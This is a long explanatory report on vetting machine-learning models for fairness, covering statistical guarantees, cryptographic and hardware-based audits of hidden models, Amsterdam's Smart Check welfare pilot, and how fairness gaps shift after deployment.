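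Errors in the recorded outcomes affect only tests that use those outcomes, such as comparisons of error rates. Thomas and colleagues (2017) note that if the data overstates one group's aptitude, the trained model will tend to favour that group. The held-out records contain the same error, so the test cannot detect it, and collecting more of these records makes the test's estimate more precise without correcting it.

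### Delayed effects, shared data and changing populations

A model can satisfy a fairness measure today and still harm a group over time. For example, a bank might approve loans for equal shares of two groups but leave one group with debts it can't repay. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a procedure called ELF that limits the chance of such an outcome. The bank needs records of what happened to applicants after an earlier model's decisions, such as their savings rate two years later. ELF can then require that, with high probability, a disadvantaged group does at least as well under the new model as under the old one.

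The records show the effects of the old model's decisions, so ELF gives more weight to past decisions that the new model would make more often. Suppose the old model approved half of the applicants of a certain kind, at random, and the new one would approve 80%. An approved applicant's savings then count 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times, and a rejected applicant's count 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times. This works only if the old model sometimes made each decision that the new one might make. A bank that always rejected people with low incomes has no records of how loans would have affected them. Weber and colleagues also warn that the guarantee fails if the world has changed since the bank collected the data, which is more likely when the effects take longer to appear.

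Another extension covers models that have not been planned yet. A data holder may convert each record into a list of numbers, called a representation, and let others train models on these. Luo, Hoag and Thomas designed a procedure, FRG, that limits the demographic parity gap of every model that uses the representation. The first version used a measure of how much information the numbers contain about a person's group. The current version, presented in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a second model to predict each person's group from the numbers. If it predicts "woman" for 60% of women and 52% of men, its gap is 8 percentage points. If it is the best possible predictor, no other model that uses the representation can have a larger gap.

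In tests on three datasets, six competing methods either exceeded the fairness limit at least 10% of the time or made less accurate predictions. But the guarantee assumes the best possible guesser, and the researchers could only train a good one, so someone with a better method might build a model with a larger gap. Making a representation fair also does not make it private. It still has a separate entry for each person, so the data holder should not release it just because it passed this test.

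*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presented Shifty, a training procedure meant to keep its fairness guarantee when the make-up of the population changes after training, for example because a hospital starts to admit more elderly patients. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tested Shifty again and found that it kept unfairness low but was much less accurate than ordinary training, by up to 30 percentage points on the Adult income dataset. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, its accuracy stayed close to 50%, about the same as random guessing.

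## Cryptographic proofs about hidden models and hidden data

A company that sells a readmission model may refuse to give it to a hospital because a copy could reach a competitor, and the hospital cannot send the company its patients' records. An ordinary fairness test needs the model and the records on the same machine, so neither side can run one alone. Cryptography offers several ways around this, but most are slow, and some prove less than an approver needs.

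### Fixing a model without showing it

A commitment is a short string of characters that ties the company to one model without revealing it. To make one, the company adds a long random number to the model file and runs both through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Cryptographers call the commitment hiding because nobody can work out the model from the string, and binding because the company cannot find a second model that produces the same string.

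Making a commitment takes seconds, so an approver should ask for one even if it uses no other cryptography. If the company later lets the hospital run the model, it can also hand over the random number so the hospital can check that the model is the approved version.

### A proof that two hidden numbers are equal

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden information is true and reveals nothing else. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists three requirements: an honest prover can always convince an honest checker of a true statement, a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false one, and even a dishonest checker learns only that the statement is true.

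Suppose the company tries its model on ten women and ten men, and the model flags five of each. The company wants to prove that the two counts are equal without revealing them. It commits to each count with the following formula, where r is a secret random number from 0 to 10:

commitment = remainder of (2^count × 3^r) after division by 23

With r = 4 for the women, the commitment is 16. With r = 7 for the men, it is 18. The company gives the approver both commitments and the difference between the random numbers, which is 3. The approver calculates 16 × 3³ = 432 and divides by 23. The remainder is 18, the same as the men's commitment. The random numbers therefore account for the whole difference between the commitments, so the counts must be equal. But the approver can't tell what the counts are, because any count from 0 to 10 gives 16 for some value of r.

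With numbers this small, a cheat could find a false difference by trial and error. Real systems use numbers too large for any computer to do this.

The company could also have made up the two fives. To show that the model produced them, it has to prove the model's whole calculation for each of the 20 people. This takes far more computing than the calculation itself. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes on graphics chips to prove a single answer from a language model with 13 billion parameters.

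### From approval to later decisions

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, explain how these tools work together, using an insurer that wants to keep its model for deciding claims secret. For the readmission model, the steps would be:

1. The company commits to its model and gives the commitment to the approver.
2. It proves to the approver that the committed model has the required property. If the proof is valid, the approver can sign the commitment.
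3. Each time the company scores a patient, it proves that the score came from the committed model. The hospital checks this proof against the signed commitment.

The third step prevents the company from getting one model approved and then using another.

The second step is harder, because whoever makes the proof has to know every input to the calculation. The company doesn't have the hospital's records, so it can't prove how large the gap is among the hospital's patients. Existing systems use other information instead, such as published averages, the company's own data or customers' queries.

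### FairZK and its bound

FairZK, which Zhang and colleagues built, needs only the model's weights and a few facts about each group. Its simplest version is for logistic regression, a kind of model that multiplies each column of a record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The difference between women's and men's average scores cannot exceed:

¼ × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ

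Here wᵢ is the weight of column i, and δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages in that column. Δᵢ is the largest distance between a person's value in that column and their own group's average. The ¼ is the steepest slope of the curve that converts totals into scores. The formula needs its second part because this curve bends, so two groups with the same average total can have different average scores.

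Suppose the readmission model gives the number of earlier admissions a weight of 0.8 and age in decades a weight of 0.4. On average, the women have had 0.1 more admissions than the men and are 0.2 decades older. The first part of the formula is ¼ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If patients can be up to 2 admissions and 3 decades away from their group's average, the second part is ½ × (1.6 + 1.2) = 1.4. The bound is therefore 1.44, which is useless to the approver because the gap can never exceed 1.

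Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with all 18 models for which they report bounds. These ranged from 1.17 to more than 2,000, and the largest were for neural networks, where the formula works through the layers one at a time and becomes looser at each. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using the bound as a score to compare models with the same structure that serve the same population. In each set of three such models, fairer models had lower scores. But two networks trained on the same income data scored 57 and 55, although their gaps were 9.5 and 0.7 points. An approver who has set a maximum gap can't tell from the score whether a model meets it.

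The bound limits only the gap in average scores, but a hospital acts on flags. If every woman scored 0.51 and every man 0.49, the averages would differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 would flag all of the women and none of the men.

The bound also assumes that the group averages describe the people the model will serve and that nobody is further from the average than Δᵢ. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking these figures from a census office. Averages are easy to publish, but a maximum can reveal a fact about one person, such as the age of the oldest patient. The hospital could avoid this by capping extreme values at fixed public limits before anyone runs the model.

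If nobody has published the figures, the hospital can calculate them from its own records and prove that it did so correctly. The company then uses these figures to prove the bound for its model. Neither the records nor the model is revealed to the other party. For a dataset of 45,222 people, the data holder's proof took 13.6 seconds.

FairZK is fast because it never runs the model on anyone's data. On an ordinary laptop, it produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Checking the proof took 16 seconds, but the file was about 1.2 gigabytes. The bounds FairZK proves are still too weak to support an approval, and Zhang and colleagues describe finding tighter ones as an open problem.

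### Proofs about training, single decisions and past decisions

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, 2023) instead proved that the training method was fair. The paper gives two reasons for not testing the finished model: the result can depend heavily on the choice of test records, and the company might have to share its model or data with the auditor. The method works for decision trees and combinations of them, with either demographic parity or equalised odds as the fairness measure. A company can certify a tree in less than two minutes. But *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) objects that a model can be fair on its training data and unfair to real customers.

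FairProof gives each customer a certificate along with the decision. The certificate contains a distance. If the customer's other characteristics changed by less than this distance, the decision would stay the same whatever the customer's sex or ethnicity. This is a form of individual fairness, so it needs no data about groups. On a German credit dataset, a certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce on average and was only 43.5 kilobytes. But Yadav and colleagues tested only tiny networks, the largest of which had ten neurons across two hidden layers, and they expect the method to become impractical for very large ones.

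FairProof can also miss discrimination through proxies. It ignores differences in protected attributes but counts all other differences, so a lender that rejected everyone from a minority neighbourhood could still issue valid certificates with large distances.

OATH, a system by Franzese and colleagues, comes closest to an ordinary group test. The company first chooses a dataset, sets a separate cut-off score for each group to bring the gap between groups within the limit, and proves that the gap is within it. Customers then sign their queries, the company signs its answers, and each customer sends the auditor a commitment to the query and the answer. Later, the company proves that the gap across all these decisions is also within the limit. Whether the company may lawfully use different cut-offs for women and men depends on the country and the use.

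Proving every decision would take too long, so the auditor picks a random sample from each group. For these, the company proves that the answers came from the committed model and that it has not altered the records. If the company misstates the gap by ε and the auditor checks ν decisions per group, the probability of catching it is at least:

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Franzese and colleagues recommend checking 7,600 decisions, or 3,800 per group. If a company understated its gap by 1 percentage point, its probability of going undetected would be at most 0.995^3,800, or about 5 in a billion. For an understatement of a quarter of a point, the probability would be at most about 0.9%. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of decisions, so checking takes less work per decision as the company makes more of them.

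Answering a query took about a quarter of a second, and the audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for logistic regression, but Zhang and colleagues put the time for a model with 42.5 million parameters at 115 days. OATH also relies on customers to describe themselves truthfully and on the company, customers and auditor not to collude. Every query has to include the protected attribute.

| System | What it proves | Data it needs | Time of the proof |
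|---|---|---|---|
| FairZK | A limit on the gap in average scores, so far too loose to use | Group averages and largest distances from them | Before use |
| Confidential-PROFITT | That the company used a fair training method | The company's training data | Before use |
| FairProof | That similar people would get the same decision | The customer's record | With each decision |
| OATH | That the gap is within a set limit | A dataset the company chooses, then customers' queries | Before use, then after a period of use |

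*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, a later version of the OATH paper, criticises certificates based on a fixed dataset because they fail when the population changes or the company is dishonest. Checking real decisions is better in both cases, but it detects an unfair model only after the model has affected people. An approver could use OATH's first proof to decide whether to allow the model, and make the later audits a condition of approval.

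### Larger networks in 2026

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that handles much larger networks than FairProof. It proves local robustness, meaning that small changes to one person's record do not change the result. For instance, a patient's risk level should not depend on a typing error in the list of symptoms.

PANDA saves time by doing most of the calculation outside the proof and then proving only that the results are valid. Networks contain many curved functions, and the calculation encloses each curve between two straight lines. Zhong and colleagues show that, for the common S-shaped curves, four checks are enough to prove that a line stays above the curve at every point in an interval. The checks are made at the two ends of the interval and at the two points where the curve is as steep as the line.

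For networks with 2.9 million parameters, PANDA took about four to six minutes to produce a proof and 10 to 14 seconds to check it. On one of FairProof's small networks, it took about half as long as FairProof. But the tested version leaves out the zero-knowledge part, so it isn't suitable for protecting a secret model. The researchers expect that adding this part would make the proof only a few times slower. The proofs also apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers rather than the original. Azkaban, a competing system from 2026, takes the rounding into account but is slower.

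This progress is of limited use for approving a model, because each proof covers only one record and its immediate surroundings. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that such a certificate does not establish fairness across the population.

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for vetting training procedures. It presents its method as the first way to prove, without revealing the data or the model, that someone trained an XGBoost model correctly on a committed dataset. XGBoost combines many decision trees and is one of the most effective methods for data in tables, such as hospital records. An approver could use such a proof to check that a finished model came from the approved procedure, but the proof would not show that the model was fair.

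### Encrypted protected attributes

Sometimes the protected attribute is the most sensitive part of the data. People may be willing to tell a bank their income but not their religion. In 2018 Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a way to use such attributes without anyone reading them. As Franzese and colleagues describe it, each customer splits the attribute into two parts and gives one to the company and the other to a regulator. The company receives the customer's other details openly.

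A simple way to split a value is to add a random number. A person whose group is coded as 1 picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37. The company gets 37 and the regulator gets 38. Either number alone could belong to someone from any group, provided that counting starts again at 0 after 99. But if the company and the regulator each add up their numbers for everyone the company flagged, the difference between the two sums is the number of group members flagged. With more than 99 people, they would use a larger range.

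In Kilbertus and colleagues' system, the company and the regulator use such parts to train a fair logistic regression model together. The regulator can later check that the company's decisions match that model. The attributes stay private only if the two do not pool their parts. A European organisation that relies on Article 4a of the AI Act would also need legal advice, because the article forbids it to pass sensitive data to others and does not mention data split in this way.

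*Verifiable Fairness* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and Van Moorsel, 2023) presents Fairness-as-a-Service, a protocol that anyone can check. Each test record has three yes-or-no entries, which allow eight combinations: whether the person belongs to the protected group, the true outcome and the model's prediction. The company encrypts each person's combination, adds a zero-knowledge proof that it is one of the eight, and sends both to an auditor, who publishes them on a public board.

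Nobody can read an individual row, but anyone can combine all the rows, which cancels out the random numbers that hide them. This leaves a total in which each combination has its own digits. With fewer than 1,000 people, for example, the first combination could count as 1, the second as 1,000 and the third as 1,000,000. A total of 12,005,030 would mean 30 people in the first, 5 in the second and 12 in the third. The protocol uses powers of two instead. The total contains eight counts, which are the numbers of right and wrong results per group that the common fairness measures require.

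Toreini and colleagues assume that the company reports outcomes and predictions honestly, so their protocol proves only that the sums are right. They suggest that an independent party could supply the true outcomes. The protocol also makes the exact totals public, which can expose someone in a very small group. To prevent this, a data holder would need to merge small groups or add noise, neither of which is part of the published protocol.

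### Secure hardware

The company and the hospital can use a special chip instead of a mathematical proof to verify the calculation. The chip has a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In a step called attestation, the chip makes a hash of the program loaded there and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The company and the hospital both read the test program beforehand and compare its hash with the signed one. If the two match, the company sends in its encrypted model and the hospital sends its encrypted records. The chip decrypts them inside the protected area, runs the test and releases only the result.

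Toreini and colleagues describe a system by Park and colleagues that calculates fairness on a protected chip. It works with any model and any fairness measure, and the company and the hospital can each keep their secret. It also avoids the main drawback of zero-knowledge proofs, which is their slowness. On large networks, PANDA's proofs took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as the same calculation without a proof, whereas a protected chip runs an ordinary program at close to normal speed.

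This approach requires special hardware and trust in its manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips, and a flaw could expose both the model and the records. The hospital can reduce the damage by keeping the machine in its own building and sending in only the columns the model needs.

### Fresh test data and the limits of a proof

Luck and colleagues show that a certificate based on test data the company already knew may not hold on fresh data, even from the same population. They address this by using test data independent of both the model and its training data. A model that passes this test will also have the required property in the population the data came from, apart from a small error that depends on the sample size.

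Luck and colleagues doubt that any audit can be secure if it uses public test data or reuses test data that the company has largely learned. A hospital's records are well suited to such an audit, because the company has usually never had access to them. The hospital should leave out any patients whose records the company used to train its model. The company should also commit to its model before the hospital draws the test records.

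Even with fresh data, a proof cannot make up for a badly chosen fairness measure or unrepresentative test records. Cryptography prevents the company from swapping the model or falsifying the calculation, and it keeps the model and the records confidential. The approver still has to choose the measure, the largest acceptable gap and the rule for selecting records.

Whether the secrecy is worth the extra effort depends mostly on the company submitting the model. If the company will let the hospital run the model under contract, a commitment and an ordinary test are enough, and both take little effort. If it refuses, secure hardware is currently the most practical way to measure the gap among the hospital's own patients. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for small models, and for companies that must convince many outsiders who share no hardware and do not trust one another.

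## Whether a passed test holds in use

Even a sound fairness test covers only the records used in it. Afterwards the model is applied to other people, and staff start to act on its results. Amsterdam tested a model for screening welfare applications, found a bias and removed most of it. When the city used the model in 2023, it was biased in the opposite direction.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

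When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and less bias.

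Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model as an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on for investigation.

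The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that their labels were partly subjective, because an official had decided in each case whether the application had been worth investigating.

The city measured fairness by comparing each group's false positive share, the proportion of everyone in the group who was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms the applicant, so all groups should bear this burden equally.

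The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that using the algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

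### The correction and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The model turned out to be biased against different people than the caseworkers were:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
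|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, test without consequences | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst under the original model, which wrongly flagged them almost twice as often as Western applicants. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Past applications that were worth investigating counted less if they came from non-Western applicants and more if they came from Western applicants. The developers did the reverse for applications that were not worth investigating.

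The correction worked on the chosen measure, making the two groups' false positive shares almost equal. The gap in false discovery rates grew, as expected from the conflict between fairness measures, and so did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not looked for. But internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

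The pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. The model's bias reversed. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at choosing them. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year or so to improve the model, but conceded that the city could not definitely say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte.

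A sample of 1,600 applications is too small to measure a 22% difference precisely. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women, a gap of 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.1 points. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin 4.1. Chance may therefore explain much of the reversal for women. Stopping was still reasonable, because a city that has promised a fair model needs evidence that the model is fair, and the pilot did not provide it.

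### Half of the training cases, 7% of the applicants

A clearer cause of the extra investigations is the training data. More than 50% of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The model was trained on people whom somebody already suspected, but was then used to assess everyone.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was one of them. The odds are then 56 to 44, or 1.27. If only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, multiplying these odds by 7/93 gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. To keep the chance at 56%, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94. The calculation assumes that applications worth investigating look the same in both sets of records, that the rest do too,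 and that the caseworkers' 7% is the true share, which it may not be.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that a higher threshold could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. An approver can catch a threshold that is too low by counting the flags in a trial run, before any true outcomes are known.

### How reporters audited the model without the records

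These details are public because the city let outsiders check its work. In early 2023 reporters asked for the code and documents, and the city shared them, along with several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented it from sharing the applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, nobody had done this before, as far as the reporters know.

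The totals were counts of right and wrong flags. They covered eight ways of dividing the applicants (by sex, three age limits, Dutch and Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood), three sets of records, and the model before and after reweighting. The reporters found the bias against parents from these counts.

The reporters acknowledge that the city could have sent them wrong or invented numbers, though they saw no sign of it. They worry more that the city could not fully reproduce its own results. It could not recreate the original split between training and test records. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall pattern was the same. A data holder can avoid this by storing the test records, the split and the exact model version when it first runs the test.

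Dividing people by one characteristic at a time also misses groups defined by a combination of characteristics. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off. An approver who worries about such a group has to request counts for that specific group, and it has to be large enough to judge.

### Whether vetting failed in Amsterdam

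On one reading, the city's vetting failed. The city tested for bias, consulted experts, chose a readable model and obtained several approvals, which led it to expect a fair and accurate model. The pilot contradicted both expectations. The only body to reject the plan outright represented welfare recipients, and it objected mainly to the plan's purpose, which no measurement of error rates could have changed.

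Another reading is that vetting worked, because the city introduced the model in stages and stopped it during the last one, after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, used its biased model for about three years and never ran code to test whether it flagged vulnerable groups more often.

The second reading is right about the process as a whole, but it doesn't show that the earlier tests predicted anything. The pilot also carried a risk of harm, because applicants whom the model wrongly flagged could be investigated. Reweighting had produced a new model, which went from internal tests to live use. The city could probably have learned the same thing with less harm to applicants by first running it on new applications without acting on the results, as it had done with the first model.

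After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, calls this "a bit like no decision". Because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, the city could not compare the two on the same applications, so nobody knows which was worse in 2023.

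### When a fairness gap carries over

The Amsterdam case is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to test a model and the data it processes in use. The effect on a fairness gap depends on what has changed. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions under which different results carry over from testing to use.

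Let V be the model's inputs, A a person's group and Y the true outcome. S is 0 for people in the test records and 1 for people in the new setting. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

- The gap in selection rates carries over if V ⊥ S | A. Within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both settings.
- The gaps in true and false positive rates carry over if V ⊥ S | A, Y. Within each group, people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of inputs in both settings.
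- The chance of an error for a person with given inputs carries over if Y ⊥ S | V. People with the same inputs are equally likely to have the outcome in both settings.

A group's overall error rate can still rise when the last condition holds. If a hospital starts to admit more women with medical conditions that the model judges poorly, the model's error rate for women will rise, even if its accuracy for each one stays the same.

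An approver can ask the data holder to check the selection-rate condition right away, because it involves only inputs and groups. Checking either of the other two conditions requires true outcomes from the new setting. Any of these checks can miss a real change if the sample is small.

Base rates often change while the rest stays roughly the same, for example when a disease becomes more common. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse the case in which each group's base rate π can change but people with the same group and outcome keep the same distribution of inputs. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, while the share of the group that the model flags becomes:

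share flagged = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Suppose the readmission model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% for both women and men, and 10% of each group are readmitted. The model flags 26% of each group. If women's readmission rate rises to 20% and the model's error rates stay the same, it flags 32% of women. Equalised odds still holds, but demographic parity fails because the flag rates now differ by 6 percentage points. Flags are also now correct more often for women (50%) than for men (31%). Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that does better than chance in each group cannot keep demographic parity through such changes unless the shifts in the two groups exactly offset each other.

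The formula also works in reverse. If the share of women flagged rises to 32%, the hospital can calculate that their base rate has risen to (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 20%, without waiting for readmission data. But a new blood test or a new way of coding diagnoses would break the assumption and make the answer wrong.

### What base rates explain about Smart Check

Amsterdam's chosen measure, the false positive share, depends on the base rate (π) because it equals FPR × (1 − π). The counts that Lighthouse Reports published for the original model imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others. Among applicants not worth investigating, the model flagged 26% of the Dutch and 44% of the others, which gave false positive shares of 13.7% and 17.7%. If the base rate had been 7% in both groups, the same model with the same false positive rates would have had shares of 24% and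 41%, and the gap would have grown from 4 points to 17.

Base rates alone do not explain the reversal. Suppose reweighting had made the false positive shares equal at base rates of 47% and 60%. The false positive rate would still have been higher for non-Dutch applicants, because a smaller share of them were in the clear. A fall in both base rates to 7% should therefore have put non-Dutch applicants at a disadvantage again, but in the pilot Dutch applicants fared worse. Something else must have contributed, such as a different mix of applicants, a change in how investigators judged them, or chance.

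### A model that was fair in the United States and unfair in Colombia

Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models that did not stay fair. One identified skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. On other cases from the same service, the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 percentage points.

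The researchers looked for the cause by comparing one factor at a time while statistically balancing the others. Every factor they compared had changed, so none of the requirements for carrying over a fairness result were met. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, some conditions were more common and others less common. The model's inputs differed even for cases with the same diagnosis. For one condition in older women, the typical case had five photographs instead of three.

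That model is several years old, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate current ones are. The second study is closer to what went wrong in Amsterdam because it tested a correction. Using records from a single medical centre in Boston, researchers trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict long stays. Adjusting its predictions to equalise the odds for different age groups reduced the largest accuracy gap between them from 7 points to 0.8. But when the researchers tried the adjusted model on patients in the centre's cardiac units, the adjustment widened the gap from about 7 points to 11.4.

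An approver should therefore treat a correction as part of the model that needs its own test wherever the model will run. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a September 2026 review, similarly concludes that success on a development test set does not show that an improvement in medical AI will persist at other institutions or with other disease rates.

### Evidence from ten years of surgery

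A model can also become less fair over time, even if it stays at the same site. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals, then tested them every quarter until 2023 on more than 1.5 million further cases. Over those years, the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%, and women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%.

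Some of the gaps between Black and white patients and between women and men changed over time. A program recalibrated each model whenever its predictions drifted for patients as a whole, which happened six times for readmission. Some updates restored fairness, and others made a gap worse. The study was exploratory and tested many measures without correcting for their number, so any single trend could be a coincidence. But it is good evidence against approving a model once and letting its owner update it freely.

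One response is to calculate in advance the worst gap in any population that differs only slightly from the sample, as *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) proposes. In 10,000 trials with credit data, this figure was usually higher than the true gap, as a safety margin should be. An approver could require it to stay within the limit. However, the method only covers small differences, so it would not protect against a fall in the base rate from 50% to 7%.

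### What staff and feedback add

In Amsterdam, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of honest women and 10% of honest men, so a test of the model alone would find no gap. If the employee who checks the flags dismisses half of the men's but only a quarter of the women's, 7.5% of honest women and 5% of honest men face an investigation.

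Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, traced such effects through a public employment service in Barcelona, where staff use a commercial platform to search for candidates and then choose whom to recommend to employers. Her audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, staff shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men.

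The audit could not establish whether the platform, the staff or the pool of candidates caused this. The platform let staff filter by sex and age, but they kept no record of their search terms, and the vendor did not disclose how it ranked people. The gap in shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates fell by half, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so the relative difference shrank too. Galdón-Clavell works for a firm that audits algorithms, but her figures support her conclusion that organisations should monitor fairness continuously.

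Using a model also changes the records that people later use to judge it. Suppose the readmission model flags 100 women and 100 men, and 60 in each group would return without extra care. The extra care prevents 10 of the women's readmissions and 40 of the men's. The records then show that 50 women and 20 men returned, so the flags look far less reliable for men, although they were equally reliable for both groups. If the developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn to rate such men as low-risk and may stop flagging the patients whom the extra care helps most.

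In welfare screening, the city learns the truth only about people it investigates. If it investigates only those the model flags, it will train each new version only on cases the previous version flagged. Investigating a small random sample of the other applications would provide the missing data, but it would burden people whom nobody suspects.

### Trials without consequences

In a silent trial, a model scores new cases in the place where staff will use it, but nobody acts on the scores. *AI as an intervention* recommends such trials because they show how a model performs under natural differences from its training conditions without putting patients at risk. An approver who cannot see the records can still follow the trial through weekly counts.

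The trial has to be large enough to compare the model's miss rates for women and men. In the veterans' data, about 8.5% of patients returned within 30 days, and the original model missed roughly 30% of them. To show that the two miss rates differ by less than 5 points, a hospital would again need about 650 people of each sex, but only returning patients count, so the trial would have to cover about 7,600 operations on women and as many on men. A three-month trial at one hospital would usually be far too short. The approver may have to accept a limit wider than 5 points, or combine data from several hospitals and check each one for large differences.

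Medicine has more experience with silent trials than other fields, but no settled method. A review led by researchers in Australia found no clear guidelines and great variation in how these trials are run, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a staged ethics approval that requires a silent phase, with fairness checks for each subgroup, before live use. Testing at the later stages is rare. HealthDay (2026) reported that only 2.5% of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States were linked to registered trials that followed new patients.

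A small live pilot can show how staff respond to the scores and whether anyone benefits, which a silent trial cannot. An approver should allow a pilot only after the silent trial has succeeded. If the pilot randomly assigns some cases to the old process, the data holder can compare its results with those of the new one, which Amsterdam could not do.

### Conditions an approval can set

An approval should name the population and the use. "Predicting readmission" is too broad. If the approved use is "offering a follow-up call to adults discharged from this hospital's surgical wards", staff know that they may not run the model in the cardiac unit or use a low score to send someone home early. Limiting what a score can trigger also limits the damage when the model is wrong. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, sets a fixed rule that the system may place a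 household in a queue but not reject it.

The approval should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that someone has to look at the model again even if nobody has noticed a problem. Some events should require a new test before that date:

- any change to the model, its threshold or its inputs, including a recalibration
- a new record system, diagnostic test or coding rule that affects the inputs
- a new group of patients, for example after a merger
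- a change beyond an agreed size in a group's base rate or in the share of the group that the model flags

Between tests, the data holder can report counts for each group. More frequent reports can reveal problems sooner but are less precise. With 500 women and 500 men per quarter and about 30% flagged, the gap in selection rates has a margin of error of 5.7 points. A full year of data reduces this to 2.8 points but may reveal a problem nine months later than quarterly data would. The approver can use quarterly figures to spot large jumps and annual ones to judge slow drift. Counts of flags are available immediately, but error rates can't be calculated until outcomes are known, and they become harder to interpret once staff act on the scores.

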